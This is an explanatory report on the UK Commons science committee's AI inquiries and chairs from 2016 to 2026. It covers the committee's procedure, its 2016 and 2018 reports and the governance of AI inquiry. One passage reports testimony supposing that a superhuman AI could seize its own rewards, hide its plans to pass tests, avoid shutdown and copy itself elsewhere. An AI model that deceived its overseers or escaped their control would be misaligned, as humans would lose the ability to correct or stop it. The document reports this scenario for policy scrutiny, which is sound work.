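# AI inquiries and chairs of the UK Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2016 to 2026

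## What the committee can do and who has chaired it

The Science and Technology Committee is a select committee of the House of Commons, the elected chamber of the UK Parliament. Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs that each examine a government department or a subject. They question witnesses in public and make recommendations but cannot enforce them. This committee opened an inquiry into robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) in March 2016 and has returned to AI several times since.

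Its name and formal remit have changed with the shape of government:

- October 2009 to 2023: Science and Technology Committee, examining the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence.
- 2023 to September 2026: Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, examining the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government created in February 2023.
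- Since September 2026: Science and Technology Committee again, with only the Government Office for Science in its formal remit, because the government abolished DSIT that summer.

Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) described the last of these changes the day before the Commons was due to vote on it, and by mid-October the committee was publishing under the restored name. When the committee first had this remit, its 2016 AI inquiry covered jobs, law and ethics, although the remit formally covered only a single advisory office.

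### How MPs choose the chair and members

Until 2010 most select committees picked their own chairs. As the Hansard Society's *How are Select Committee Chairs elected?* explains, this gave government whips (the MPs who manage their party's votes) a good deal of influence, since committees normally have a government majority. Now the whole House elects most chairs by secret ballot. MPs rank the candidates, and the last-placed candidate drops out each round until someone has a majority.

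After a general election, the Speaker's office uses an unpublished formula to work out how many chairs each party should have, and the whips then negotiate over which party gets which committee. In 2024 Labour received 18 chairs, the Conservatives five and the Liberal Democrats three. Only MPs from the party allocated a chair may stand for it, but every MP may vote. The Institute for Government's *Election of select committee chairs and members in the House of Commons* sets out these rules and reports that 17 chairs were uncontested in 2017 and 13 in 2020. Stephen Metcalfe won the science committee chair in October 2016 after a close contest that went to four rounds, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Select Committee Chairs announced* (2016). Greg Clark was the only nominee for the post in October 2022.

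A committee of this type usually has 11 members, including the chair. By convention, ministers and opposition spokespeople do not serve. Parties get seats roughly in proportion to their strength in the Commons and fill them through internal ballots, and the House then approves the full list. The governing party therefore usually has a majority. Conservatives held six of the 11 seats in summer 2023, and Labour held seven in November 2026. With everyone present, a report that criticises the government can pass only if some of the government's own MPs vote for it. The exception since 2015 was the parliament of 2017 to 2019, when no party had a majority in the Commons, Conservatives held five of the 11 committee seats and a Liberal Democrat was in the chair.

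### Powers and their limits

The committee's strongest power on paper is to "send for persons, papers and records", which the Commons delegates to it. According to Hannah White's *In contempt?*, this power lets a departmental committee compel witnesses who are within the UK. That limit matters for AI inquiries because most of the companies that build the most capable models have their headquarters in the United States or China, and an executive in California can choose whether to attend.

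Within the UK, committees cannot summon ministers or members of the House of Lords, though ministers normally attend by convention. They also cannot force a witness who attends to answer. In a hearing transcript published by UK Parliament, the Commons Privileges Committee, which deals with breaches of Parliament's rights, treated the powers to do these things as new ones that it had chosen not to seek.

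If a witness refuses to attend, the committee can ask the House to order them to. If the witness ignores that order as well, the House may find them in contempt of Parliament and issue a formal rebuke, or admonishment. Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* describes the power to fine or imprison as theoretical. The Hansard Society recounts a well-known case in which Dominic Cummings, former campaign director of the Brexit group Vote Leave, declined to give evidence to another committee's inquiry into "fake news", and still did not come after that committee invoked its formal power. For a company, the more likely consequence of refusing is bad publicity, which will matter much more to some companies than to others.

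A select committee cannot make law, order a department to change its policy, or license, inspect or fine an AI developer. Bills go to a different kind of committee, which MPs set up for each bill and dissolve afterwards. The government can reject every recommendation in a select committee's report, but according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, it "has undertaken to reply within two months" when possible, and may ask the committee for longer.

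### How an inquiry runs

The members choose the subject of each inquiry together. The chair has a large say, but the Hansard Society points out that a chair cannot formally launch an inquiry alone, and that one who acts without enough support from the members may struggle to keep them united later. In December 2024 the committee also asked the public what it should investigate. Its *What should MPs put under the microscope?* (2026) reports more than 300 responses, with worries about AI among the main themes. The committee invited several researchers who had responded to pitch their work in person, and one result was an inquiry into low-energy computing.

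The committee then issues a call for evidence, which lists its questions and invites anyone to send a written submission. Members question witnesses, usually in small panels, at hearings that the public can watch. The committee publishes the transcripts, and its reports cite them by question number so that readers can check what a witness told MPs. It may also make visits and hire outside specialists by the day. The permanent staff is small. The committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) lists nine people, including four committee specialists, and they also had to cover the rest of science policy.

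Not every hearing leads to a report. In late March 2026, Beyond the Vote's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee*, a web page that tracks the committee's work, listed 31 open "inquiries", including ones on phone theft and asteroids, but the newest report on the page was number three. Many of the 31 were single sessions or routine hearings with officials.

After the committee has taken evidence, its staff draft a report and the chair puts it to the members in private. The minutes printed with the committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) record one such meeting. On 13 September 2016 the chair proposed the draft, and the members considered it paragraph by paragraph and agreed paragraphs 1 to 99 without a recorded vote. Five of the committee's ten members attended, four Conservatives and one from the Scottish National Party. No Labour member was there, but the text still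 counted as the whole committee's. A member who objects to a draft can propose an amendment and force a vote, which the chair can lose, and the minutes then list who voted which way.

The committee publishes a report some weeks after agreeing it. This took four weeks in 2016 and six in 2023, when members agreed a report on 19 July and released it on 31 August. The government should then reply within two months. The committee can publish the reply with its own comments or take more evidence.

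After that, any further step requires a decision, and the committee always has newer subjects to consider. It may open a follow-up inquiry, as it did in March 2026 on social media and harmful algorithms. The chair may also present the committee's work in the Commons chamber. Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026) contains the transcript of one such statement, made on 9 July 2026. The chair had up to ten minutes to speak before taking questions from other MPs.

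### Reports, letters and speeches

A report is the committee's formal view. Members from several parties have had the chance to amend it, and the government has undertaken to respond to it. News coverage often doesn't distinguish reports from other material that carries different weight.

A letter from the chair is faster and less formal than a report. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, the current chair, wrote to the AI minister in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) (ARIA is a public agency that funds research). She put eight questions, asked for answers within two weeks and said she intended to publish both the letter and the reply. She wrote as "I", where a report would use "we". A report would also have taken far longer, as the 2023 one took nine months from the launch of the inquiry to the members' agreement. Letters make up most of what the committee publishes. Of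 the 20 recent items on Beyond the Vote's page in March 2026, 19 were correspondence, most of it incoming, and one was a report. The "chair comment" in a press notice is less formal still. It is a quotation that introduces or explains the committee's work and needs no reply.

Members also speak for themselves in debates, articles and interviews. The committee has not agreed these remarks, and they do not bind its other members. The same applies to the chair, unless the chair is expressly speaking for the committee, as in the statement of July 2026. If a member calls for a law on AI, that does not mean the committee has called for one.

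### The chairs since 2015

The Institute for Government reports, based on its research, that the chair affects a select committee's impact more than any other factor. Five people have been elected chair of this committee since 2015, and a sixth filled in between elected chairs. The dates below come from UK Parliament's records of the roles held by Nicola Blackwood, Tania Mathias, Stephen Metcalfe, Norman Lamb, Greg Clark and Chi Onwurah, and also from the committee's minutes for Mathias.

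| Chair | Party | In the chair | Main AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicola Blackwood | Conservative | 18 June 2015 to 19 July 2016 | Opened the robotics and AI inquiry |
| Tania Mathias (interim) | Conservative | From 19 July 2016, by resolution of the committee, until the election of a successor | Took the robotics and AI report through the committee |
| Stephen Metcalfe | Conservative | 19 October 2016 to 3 May 2017 | In post when the government's reply to that report fell due |
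| Norman Lamb | Liberal Democrat | 12 July 2017 to 6 November 2019 | Inquiry into algorithms in decision-making |
| Greg Clark | Conservative | 29 January 2020 to 13 July 2022, and 11 October 2022 to 30 May 2024 | Inquiry into the governance of AI |
| Chi Onwurah | Labour | Since 11 September 2024 | Inquiries into harmful algorithms and into AI and copyright; letters on AI safety |

Clark's tenure was interrupted for three months in 2022. Times Higher Education reported that he gave up the chair in July to become secretary of state for levelling-up, housing and communities in the last days of Boris Johnson's government, and returned after Liz Truss became prime minister. Nine days after his return, the committee launched its inquiry into the governance of AI. Parliament's record of his first spell lists him only as a "member", but Research Professional News (2020) confirms that he won the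 chair in January 2020, beating Metcalfe.

Clark had been minister for universities and science from July 2014 to May 2015 and business secretary from July 2016 to July 2019 (Research Professional News, 2024). His party was in power while he was chair. In 2024 he announced that he would leave Parliament at that year's election (Research Professional News, 2024).

Onwurah trained as an engineer at Imperial College London and has been a Labour MP in Newcastle since 2010. She spent most of her years in opposition speaking for Labour on science, innovation or digital policy, and was shadow minister for science, research and innovation from 2020 to 2024. She also sat on the committee under Clark for about ten weeks in spring 2020. Like Clark, she has chaired the committee while her own party was in government.

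Two of the five elected chairs, Blackwood and Clark, left to become ministers. A chair from the governing party may hope to join the ministers he or she is questioning, though Clark's case also shows the advantage of a chair who knows how departments work.

General elections interrupt the committee's work more than reshuffles do. Each election ends the chair's term, and the new committee cannot start until the House has elected a chair and approved the members. This left a gap of about four months in 2017, nearly four around the 2019 election and about five in 2024. If a government reply arrives during a gap, there is no committee to read it, and the MPs who eventually do may not have heard any of the evidence.

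Because the committee can only recommend, the quality of a report is a poor measure of an inquiry on its own. Five questions give a fuller one:

1. What prompted the inquiry?
2. Whom did the committee hear?
3. What did it ask for?
4. What did the government reply?
5. What happened then?

The fifth question is the hardest to answer because governments sometimes adopt a recommendation under another name, or have their own reasons for doing what a committee wanted. A policy that follows a report therefore need not have come from it.

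## The 2016 report on robotics and AI and the 2018 report on algorithms

The committee asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, but the government was unable to produce one. The committee then opened its first AI inquiry on 22 March 2016 (UK Parliament, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*). A week earlier, AlphaGo, a program built by the London company Google DeepMind, had completed a four-games-to-one win over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

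The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses over two hearings. The witnesses included robotics and computing academics, research funders, Deloitte, Microsoft, the robot maker ABB and Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. The government gave its evidence in writing and no minister appeared, so members could not question one in public about the missing statement.

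DeepMind also sent written evidence, and on 6 June three members, including the then chair Nicola Blackwood, visited its offices and met two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis. They discussed the history of game-playing computers, how AlphaGo trained, and the company's work on health, ethics and safety, according to an annex to the report. DeepMind said that its app for detecting acute kidney injury did not use AI, and that the company was talking to other developers about standards. Newspapers had been reporting for weeks on DeepMind's access to NHS patient records. The committee covered that controversy in the body of its report, but the annex does not mention it. The annex is only a summary, so it is unclear whether the members raised the issue.

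### Jobs

The evidence included a 2014 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford that 35% of UK jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. Similar research by the Bank of England suggested that up to 15 million jobs could be at risk. Angus Knowles-Cutler of Deloitte, which had published the Oxford estimate, told MPs that the two researchers had worked "purely from a technology point of view". They had asked which jobs machines could do, without allowing for social and political resistance, the difficulty of installing the technology, or whether a human worker would still be cheaper. The 35% figure is therefore an estimate of the share of jobs exposed to automation, not a forecast of unemployment.

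Deloitte was fairly optimistic, pointing out that UK employment had more than doubled during 150 years of technological change. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, was less sure that this pattern would continue. Osborne worried that the new jobs might pay too little to make up for the old ones. In its own modelling, Deloitte found that jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times more vulnerable to automation than those paying £100,000 or more.

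The committee didn't choose between these views. It asked for retraining and lifelong learning, which would be useful whichever view was right. It also asked the government to publish its Digital Strategy, which had been due in January 2016.

### Verification, transparency, bias and liability

Verification means checking that a system does what its makers intended. The computer scientist Nick Jennings said at the committee's May hearing that engineers can prove certain things about fixed software if they invest in the right tools (*Oral evidence*, 2016). A system that keeps learning after its release is harder to verify because it may stop behaving as it did in testing. Innovate UK told the committee that "no clear paths exist" for verifying such systems. Osborne partly blamed researchers, who had concentrated on slightly better performance and treated interpreting their algorithms as a secondary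 goal.

The committee also used AlphaGo as its example of poor transparency. The program had won one game with a move so odd that commentators thought it had malfunctioned, and nobody could fully work out the reason for it. Not knowing the reason matters much more in medicine or finance than in a board game. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, pointed out that transparency comes in degrees. A system may be clear to its programmers but not to its users or the public, and people may understand its reasoning only in outline. Blackwood suggested that most people would never follow the algorithms and might instead learn to trust a separate process that checked them. Cotton-Barratt thought this would be useful but said that too few people were working on it.

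As an example of bias, the committee cited Google's photo app, which had labelled images of black people as gorillas. Image-recognition systems learn from examples, so one trained mostly on white faces will be worse at recognising other faces.

Liability came up mainly over driverless cars. The Law Society asked whether the manufacturer, the software developer or the owner should be liable when a car causes one harm to avoid another. Courts could settle the question case by case, but only after someone had been hurt. In July 2016 the government proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover product liability once a driver had handed over control. Autonomous weapons raised a similar problem. Richard Moyes of Article 36 wanted a human to specify every target, while the government considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. The committee listed accountability among its concerns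 but made no specific recommendation on weapons or liability law.

### The case for a Commission on AI

The committee's main proposal on governance is in paragraphs 71 to 74 of the report. Its reasoning ran as follows:

- It was too soon to set regulations for the whole sector.
- Scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social issues still had to begin immediately, both to keep development socially beneficial and to build public trust.
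- The field was moving fast, so someone had to keep reassessing whether it needed governing.
- The UK had unusual expertise in these questions, but nobody was coordinating it.

The committee therefore recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The Commission would establish principles for developing and using AI and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". Its members would include engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, along with people from industry, campaign groups and the public.

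Several witnesses had argued for restraint in regulating AI. The trade body techUK warned that over-regulation at this stage could stifle innovation and cause the UK to lose its lead. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, wanted developers to test driverless cars openly in Britain first, and regulation to follow once people knew what the problems were. Jennings added that a driverless car and a speech-recognition device carry very different risks, so rules should apply to uses of AI rather than the underlying methods.

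The arguments for starting early concerned trust and timing. Jennings contrasted fertility treatment, where an ethics commission under Baroness Warnock in the 1980s preceded a regulator, with genetically modified crops, where he thought public engagement had come too late. Geoff Mulgan, chief executive of the innovation charity Nesta, had called in February 2016 for a Machine Intelligence Commission that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" new technology. Mike Wilson of ABB said that standards and legal frameworks were falling behind robotics, and Innovate UK reported that researchers and companies were asking for a framework they could plan around. Cotton-Barratt was concerned that early rules tend to stay in place, so lawmakers should design them to survive "quite radical improvements" in what AI can do.

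These positions were closer than they sound. TechUK also called frameworks for discussing the ethical questions "vital", and Buckingham's plan to regulate later depended on somebody gathering information in the meantime, which a Commission could have done. The weakness of the committee's compromise was that it set no test for when it would no longer be too soon to regulate. The committee did not call for AI legislation until seven years later.

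### How far advanced AI figured

The committee wrote little about the possibility of machines that match or exceed human intelligence. Its introduction quotes an article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction "would be a mistake, and potentially our worst mistake ever". The same paragraph notes a continuing debate about when general AI might arrive and whether it is possible.

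At the hearing in May 2016, Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked what he called the "Terminator" question, whether AI could get out of control. Buckingham replied that science fiction distracts from jobs and growth, and Jennings said that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime". Cotton-Barratt, on the next panel, cited surveys of AI researchers in which the average expert saw an even chance of human-level AI in almost all domains by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but thought MPs should take their judgment seriously.

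Chris Green, a Conservative member, then asked how to align AI systems with human moral codes. Cotton-Barratt answered that researchers were still drawing up agendas for that work. He later said that alignment might turn out to be easy or hard, and that the government should not assume it would be easy. He recommended supporting research into it.

The committee left both the dates and the exchange on alignment out of its report. It used a joint submission from the Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute only for the suggestion of a "Warnock-Style" commission. It also twice cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a June 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley on engineering AI systems to operate safely and reliably. The paper appears beside news that DeepMind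 and Oxford academics were developing a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt a system without the system learning to prevent them. The committee chose its reading well for 2016, but it gave safety one word in its list of issues to monitor and made no recommendation specifically about advanced AI. In the press notice, which WiredGov carried as *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), the interim chair Tania Mathias said AI had "some way to go" before it resembled Star Wars.

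### What became of the Commission

The Alan Turing Institute was willing to host the proposed commission. In a letter of 21 October 2016, quoted by Tech Monitor, its chief executive, Sir Alan Wilson, wrote that if the recommendation went ahead, the institute "would very much welcome the opportunity to lead the creation of the Commission". Stephen Metcalfe, the committee's new chair, welcomed the offer.

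A letter from the prime minister to the government's chief scientific adviser gave an early sign of the government's priorities (10 Downing Street, 2016). Writing on 30 November about a different robotics report, the prime minister mentioned the committee's case for a government strategy and better science skills, but not the Commission.

The government formally replied on 16 January 2017. According to the committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018), the government said that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working on the matter. The Royal Society (2016) had described that work, a "rapid review" of data science and its governance, on the day the committee's report came out. The government was therefore answering a request for a permanent body by pointing to an existing, one-off project. In a Royal Society statement (2017), the academies' project leaders welcomed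 the signal that ministers would draw on expert advice. Their report appeared in June 2017, and the committee found that it covered important principles of data protection but "did not tackle algorithms more generally".

In November 2017 the government announced a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the closest equivalent to the Commission. It would review how the UK governed data and AI and advise ministers on ethical, safe and innovative uses. The committee's part in creating the Centre is hard to establish. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) partly credited the academies' recommendation for better stewardship of data, and the committee had been asking for a data ethics council since early 2016.

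The Centre took on some of the Commission's intended work. It was to be a government advisory body on uses of data "including AI", whereas the Commission would have been based at the Turing and covered the development of AI and possible limits on it. WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) describes how ministers looked to the Centre, a new Office for AI and an AI Council to act together. The committee welcomed the Centre in 2018 but observed that more than two years had passed since it first asked for an oversight body.

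### The robotics Leadership Council

The committee's other main request concerned a Leadership Council for robotics, which the government had already promised. In July 2014 a group of academics and industrialists published a national robotics strategy, which recommended a council of senior people from industry, universities and government to oversee it. Greg Clark, then the science minister and later the committee's chair, agreed in March 2015. "I have asked officials to implement this recommendation," he wrote to David Lane and Buckingham, who had both helped write the strategy.

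When Stringer asked in May 2016 when the council would start, Buckingham replied that nobody had set it up because of a change of government and "a slight change of direction". The committee asked the government why, and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy answered that "things have moved on since then", citing a meeting of senior officials from across government and a new official responsible for robotics in the department. Clark, whose promise had lapsed, had headed that department since July 2016.

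Witnesses thought the lack of coordination was damaging. Paul Mason of Innovate UK told MPs that 2,400 robots had been installed in the UK in 2015, compared with 75,000 in China. About 80% of funding for UK robotics research came from the European Union, which the country had just voted to leave. The committee called government leadership "noticeably lacking" and asked for the council "without further delay" and a government-backed robotics strategy. Nearly a decade later, Lane was co-chairing another body, the Robotics Growth Partnership. In *Response to the Smart Machines Strategy 2035*, Vallance (2025) thanked the partnership on the government's behalf for another robotics strategy.

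### Algorithms in decision-making

Stephanie Mathisen of the campaign group Sense about Science suggested the second inquiry. She asked the committee to examine whether algorithms worsen or reduce bias, and how people could challenge algorithmic decisions. The committee launched the inquiry in February 2017 and, after that year's election interrupted it, resumed it under Norman Lamb. It heard 21 witnesses, this time including a minister, Margot James, and the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection.

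One of its examples was a tool that Durham Constabulary used to help officers decide whether a suspect could avoid prosecution by completing a programme. Its developers had trained it on more than 100,000 custody events, and it predicted reoffending from 34 factors, including age, gender and postcode.

In its May 2018 report, the committee said that algorithms affecting the public should be transparent by default. It asked the government to publish a list of where central government used algorithms with significant effects, and to appoint a minister to oversee them. *Government must help citizens challenge algorithm decisions, MPs conclude* (Trendall, 2018) reported that the committee also urged ministers to consider a legally enforceable "right to explanation". According to the committee's digest, *How should the Government ensure responsible use of algorithms?*, an explanation should be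 good enough for a reasonable person to challenge the decision.

European data protection law, which took effect that month, already seemed to contain such a right, but its reach was doubtful. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS evidence on the use of algorithms in decision making* (2017) quoted legal scholars who doubted that the right existed or could work. It added that naming the algorithm without releasing its training data might leave people unable to contest a result. In a Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament (2020), a peer objected that the law covered only fully automated decisions, and that few highly significant decisions are fully automated. On that reading, the law would not cover the Durham tool, which advised officers.

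The government replied on 10 September 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making inquiry*. Civil Service World's *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'* reported that the government was broadly positive about transparency but had no plans for legally binding measures to let people challenge algorithmic decisions, and would not commit to the list or the ministerial champion. Lamb then wrote to the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, asking her to respond to the call for a legal route of challenge, according to Civil Service World's *Science committee chair seeks clarity on ICO's role in algorithms oversight*. In February 2020, three months after Lamb left the chair, the peer in the Lords debate cited the committee's recommendation when arguing for stronger protection.

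## The governance of AI inquiry under Greg Clark, 2022 to 2024

In autumn 2022 the government was preparing a white paper setting out its plans for governing AI. On 20 October the committee opened an inquiry to examine those plans and to ask whether and how the UK should regulate AI. The committee's web page for the inquiry, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, mentions biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and unexplained decisions, much the same concerns as in 2018. Written evidence was due by 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

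AI then developed so quickly that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee decided to publish an interim report. By the time the report appeared on 31 August 2023, the committee had received over 100 written submissions and heard 24 people, including AI researchers, a science teacher, the head of the performers' union Equity and the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence. It had also questioned Google, BT and Microsoft in February 2023. By the end of the inquiry it had heard 33 witnesses, including the science secretary. Members also visited Boston, Washington and Brussels.

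### The Twelve Challenges

In its interim report, the committee set out Twelve Challenges of AI governance and asked the government to address all of them. The interim report mostly described problems, and the committee proposed answers in its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024).

| Challenge | Problem described in 2023 | What the committee wanted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
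| Bias | AI can introduce or entrench unfair treatment | Developers and users of AI to reduce bias, not just admit to it |
| Privacy | AI can identify people and exploit their data in unwelcome ways | Data protection rules that keep up with AI |
| Misrepresentation | AI can fake a person's words or conduct | Penalties or other accountability for those who make fakes or let them spread |
| Access to data | Few organisations hold the huge datasets that powerful AI needs | Wider access to data, with responsible management |
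| Access to compute | Few organisations can afford enough computing power | Wider access to computing power |
| Black box | Some systems cannot explain their results | Acceptance that some will stay unexplainable, and checks on their outputs |
| Open source | Open code helps innovation, but closed code may make harms easier to regulate | A diverse and competitive market, whether models are open or closed |
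| Intellectual property | Some AI uses other people's work | A licensing framework for training on copyrighted material |
| Liability | It is unclear who should answer for harm when third parties misuse AI | Government and regulators to help settle this, as well as courts |
| Employment | AI will disrupt jobs | Education that equips workers to question the technology |
| International coordination | AI crosses borders, so its governance must too | Co-operation, but not necessarily a global regime |
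| Existential | Some people see AI as a major threat to human life | Attention to the risk, with most policy work on present problems |

The committee called its answers "provisional illustrations", and most are aims rather than measures a minister could adopt. The copyright proposal is the most specific. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin of the trade body UK Music had told MPs that he had seen no evidence of AI companies asking to license music for training.

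The most detailed evidence on bias concerned police facial recognition. The software compares faces on camera with a watchlist and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's system and found that it was biased against black people at low thresholds. Tony Mansfield, a scientist at the laboratory, believed that the force did not use thresholds that low. The campaign group Big Brother Watch said that the force had done so in 2017 and 2018. The committee recorded both views without deciding between them. Either way, the same software could be fair or unfair depending on a setting that the police control, so testing it once would not be enough.

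### Open source and black boxes

Some of the challenges conflict with each other. When a developer releases a model as open source, anyone can inspect, run and change it. The non-profit Creative Commons told the committee that this would spread the ability to build AI beyond a few companies. Mihaela van der Schaar of the University of Cambridge wanted health authorities to encourage open platforms that outsiders could inspect and test. But the committee quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who expected it would one day be "quite easy" to do great harm with such models. Matt Clifford, an adviser to the prime minister, later told MPs that opponents regard open release as "irreversible proliferation", because a developer cannot take back a model once it is public.

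Clark raised this dilemma with Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, at the committee's hearing on 13 December 2023. He suggested that a government that called itself pro-innovation might be expected to favour open source. Donelan preferred to judge open release by how dangerous a model's capabilities are. The committee's eventual answer, a competitive market, addresses the concentration of power but not misuse. Donelan's approach is better suited to misuse, but it requires someone to measure a model's capabilities before its release.

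On the black box challenge, the law firm Burges Salmon told the committee that better-performing models tend to be harder to explain. Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, thought it "a counsel of despair" to assume that future systems would be unexplainable, and wanted policymakers to demand more transparency. A group of researchers and medical professionals in Birmingham pointed out that other parts of medicine are also hard to explain. They thought explanations were desirable but not essential if a tool is demonstrably safe and effective.

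By 2024 the committee had moved towards the Birmingham group's position. In 2018 it had wanted algorithms that affect the public to be transparent by default, but now it put more weight on testing their outputs. Tests can show how often a model is wrong and for which groups, which helps a regulator approving a diagnostic tool more than it helps a rejected job applicant who wants to know whether the model was wrong about them.

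### The existential challenge

Existential risk is the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or an equally irreversible catastrophe. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee discussed it at the inquiry's first hearing, on 25 January 2023. The witnesses were Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, and Michael Osborne, the Oxford professor whose work on automation had featured in the 2016 report.

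Cohen said that "superhuman" AI, meaning AI that can do almost any task better than people, "could kill everyone". He compared training an AI to training a dog with treats. The dog learns to do whatever earns a treat, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it no longer has to obey. A bear would probably take the treats by force. Developers also train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want. Cohen argued that if a system could take control of its own rewards, its training would favour doing that over following instructions. It would then use as much energy as it could to stay in control, leaving none for humans.

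He thought that systems that only make predictions or imitate humans would not behave this way, so he proposed regulating a narrow class of systems, those that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. This would leave most economically valuable AI alone and avoid the problem that nobody agrees on a definition of AI.

Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative and former chair of the committee, asked why people could not "just pull the plug". Cohen replied that a much smarter system would avoid raising suspicion while people could still switch it off, and might copy itself onto another machine. Metcalfe called this unrealistic and asked whether consistent results could make up for a lack of explanation. Cohen said that testing would not help much against a catastrophe. A system that could hide its plans could presumably pass the tests too. The committee later emphasised checking outputs,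 which does not answer that objection.

Other members also differed. Aaron Bell, a Conservative, saw a parallel with fears that the particle accelerator at CERN would end the universe. Cohen replied that researchers had investigated and dismissed those fears, whereas the concern about AI remained after closer study. Dawn Butler, a Labour member, was "very worried and nervous" because AI pursues the goals people give it, which may not be the ones they intended. Graham Stringer, who had asked the "Terminator" question in 2016, later reported that most people the committee met in the United States were relaxed about AI. The exceptions were academics who worried less about the technology than about the small group of people who controlled it.

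Osborne endorsed Cohen's evidence and called the bleak scenario realistic, though not immediate. He argued that a technology with the abilities that let humans transform the planet could endanger humans, just as humans had endangered other species. He also feared an arms race between the United States and China, and among technology companies. The control of nuclear weapons gave him some hope that countries could agree on limits for AI.

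The interim report took no position on how likely any of this was. "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life", the committee wrote, and "if that is a possibility, governance needs to provide protections for national security". The phrase "national security" fits Cohen's scenario poorly, since his concern was a system that no country controls. It better describes the dangers raised by Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, and Richard Moulange of Cambridge, who had warned that AI could help people develop new biological or chemical weapons, or could weaken nuclear deterrence. According to *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, CLTR's summary of their submission, they also suggested that extreme risks might need regulation that cuts across sectors and anticipates problems.

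The committee also quoted sceptics. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, thought that talk of human-level AI left no room to discuss other outcomes. A journalist at MIT Technology Review suggested that what sounds like bad science fiction may be just that. Both comments came from the magazine's newsletters, so MPs had not asked questions about them, as they had about Cohen's evidence.

Elsewhere in the report, the committee said that people should not see AI as "a form of magic", or as something that creates sentient machines that can improve themselves and make independent decisions. This was a fair warning about ChatGPT in 2023, but it does not rebut Cohen's argument, which depends on a system's ability to plan, not its sentience. It also conflicts with the evidence of Osborne, who had named autonomy as one of AI's core characteristics.

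The committee made no recommendation specifically about AI escaping human control. It doubted that a pause in development was "deliverable", and warned that leading companies might support regulation to protect themselves from competitors. It wanted the government's planned AI safety summit to include a wide range of countries and discuss all twelve challenges. It also proposed a separate forum in which democracies could work on their mutual protection.

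At the Bletchley Park summit in early November 2023, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. At a committee hearing on 8 November, Clark told two of the summit's organisers that work on frontier models was valuable but that it was important to deal with "here-and-now risks" at the same time. His examples included biased screening of tenants and faked videos in elections. Clifford, one of the two, agreed that bias was a safety issue. He described a demonstration at the summit in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class.

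Tracey Crouch, a Conservative, said at the same hearing that she found some of the evidence on AI's potential harms "quite frightening" and had little confidence that the government would control the technology properly. Metcalfe asked whether AI might become sentient. Clifford thought this extremely unlikely but mostly irrelevant, because someone attacked by a killer robot would not care whether it was sentient. He added that some experts considered human-level AI possible within the decade.

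### The argument over a bill

The government's white paper, published in March 2023, set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions and obtain redress. Existing regulators would apply them in their own sectors. The government did not plan to put the principles into law at first, but expected eventually to require regulators to have "due regard" to them.

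The committee, which in 2016 had thought it too soon to regulate the whole sector, supported the use of existing regulators but now wanted legislation. It had three reasons:

- The parliamentary session due to begin in November 2023 would be the last before a general election. If the government missed it, a new law was unlikely before late 2025.
- By then other countries' rules, especially the European Union's AI Act, might have become the standard. In a press notice, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee compared this to the EU's data protection law, GDPR, which had become hard to deviate from.
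- The government already expected to need a duty on regulators.

The committee therefore called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" and for a review of whether regulators had the powers and resources they needed. At a minimum, the bill would have included the duty on regulators. That duty alone would have placed no new obligation on the companies building frontier models, so it would have done little about the risks Cohen described.

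The King's Speech, which lists the government's planned legislation, included no AI bill. At the hearing the next day, Crouch and Clark pressed Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, on the omission. Mian said the department had seen no evidence that regulators lacked powers. Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission could stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, and Mian could not say. Clark said it would be a "bizarre remarkable coincidence" if no regulator's powers needed even a small change. Mian replied that Parliament had been updating the law, for example through the Online Safety Act. Clark took this as evidence that AI might require changes to other laws too.

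Clifford made a better case for waiting. He argued that, outside frontier AI, the technology mostly increases the scale of familiar harms, so regulators may need more staff and expertise rather than new powers. Clark accepted that this was possible but said the government should check rather than assume it.

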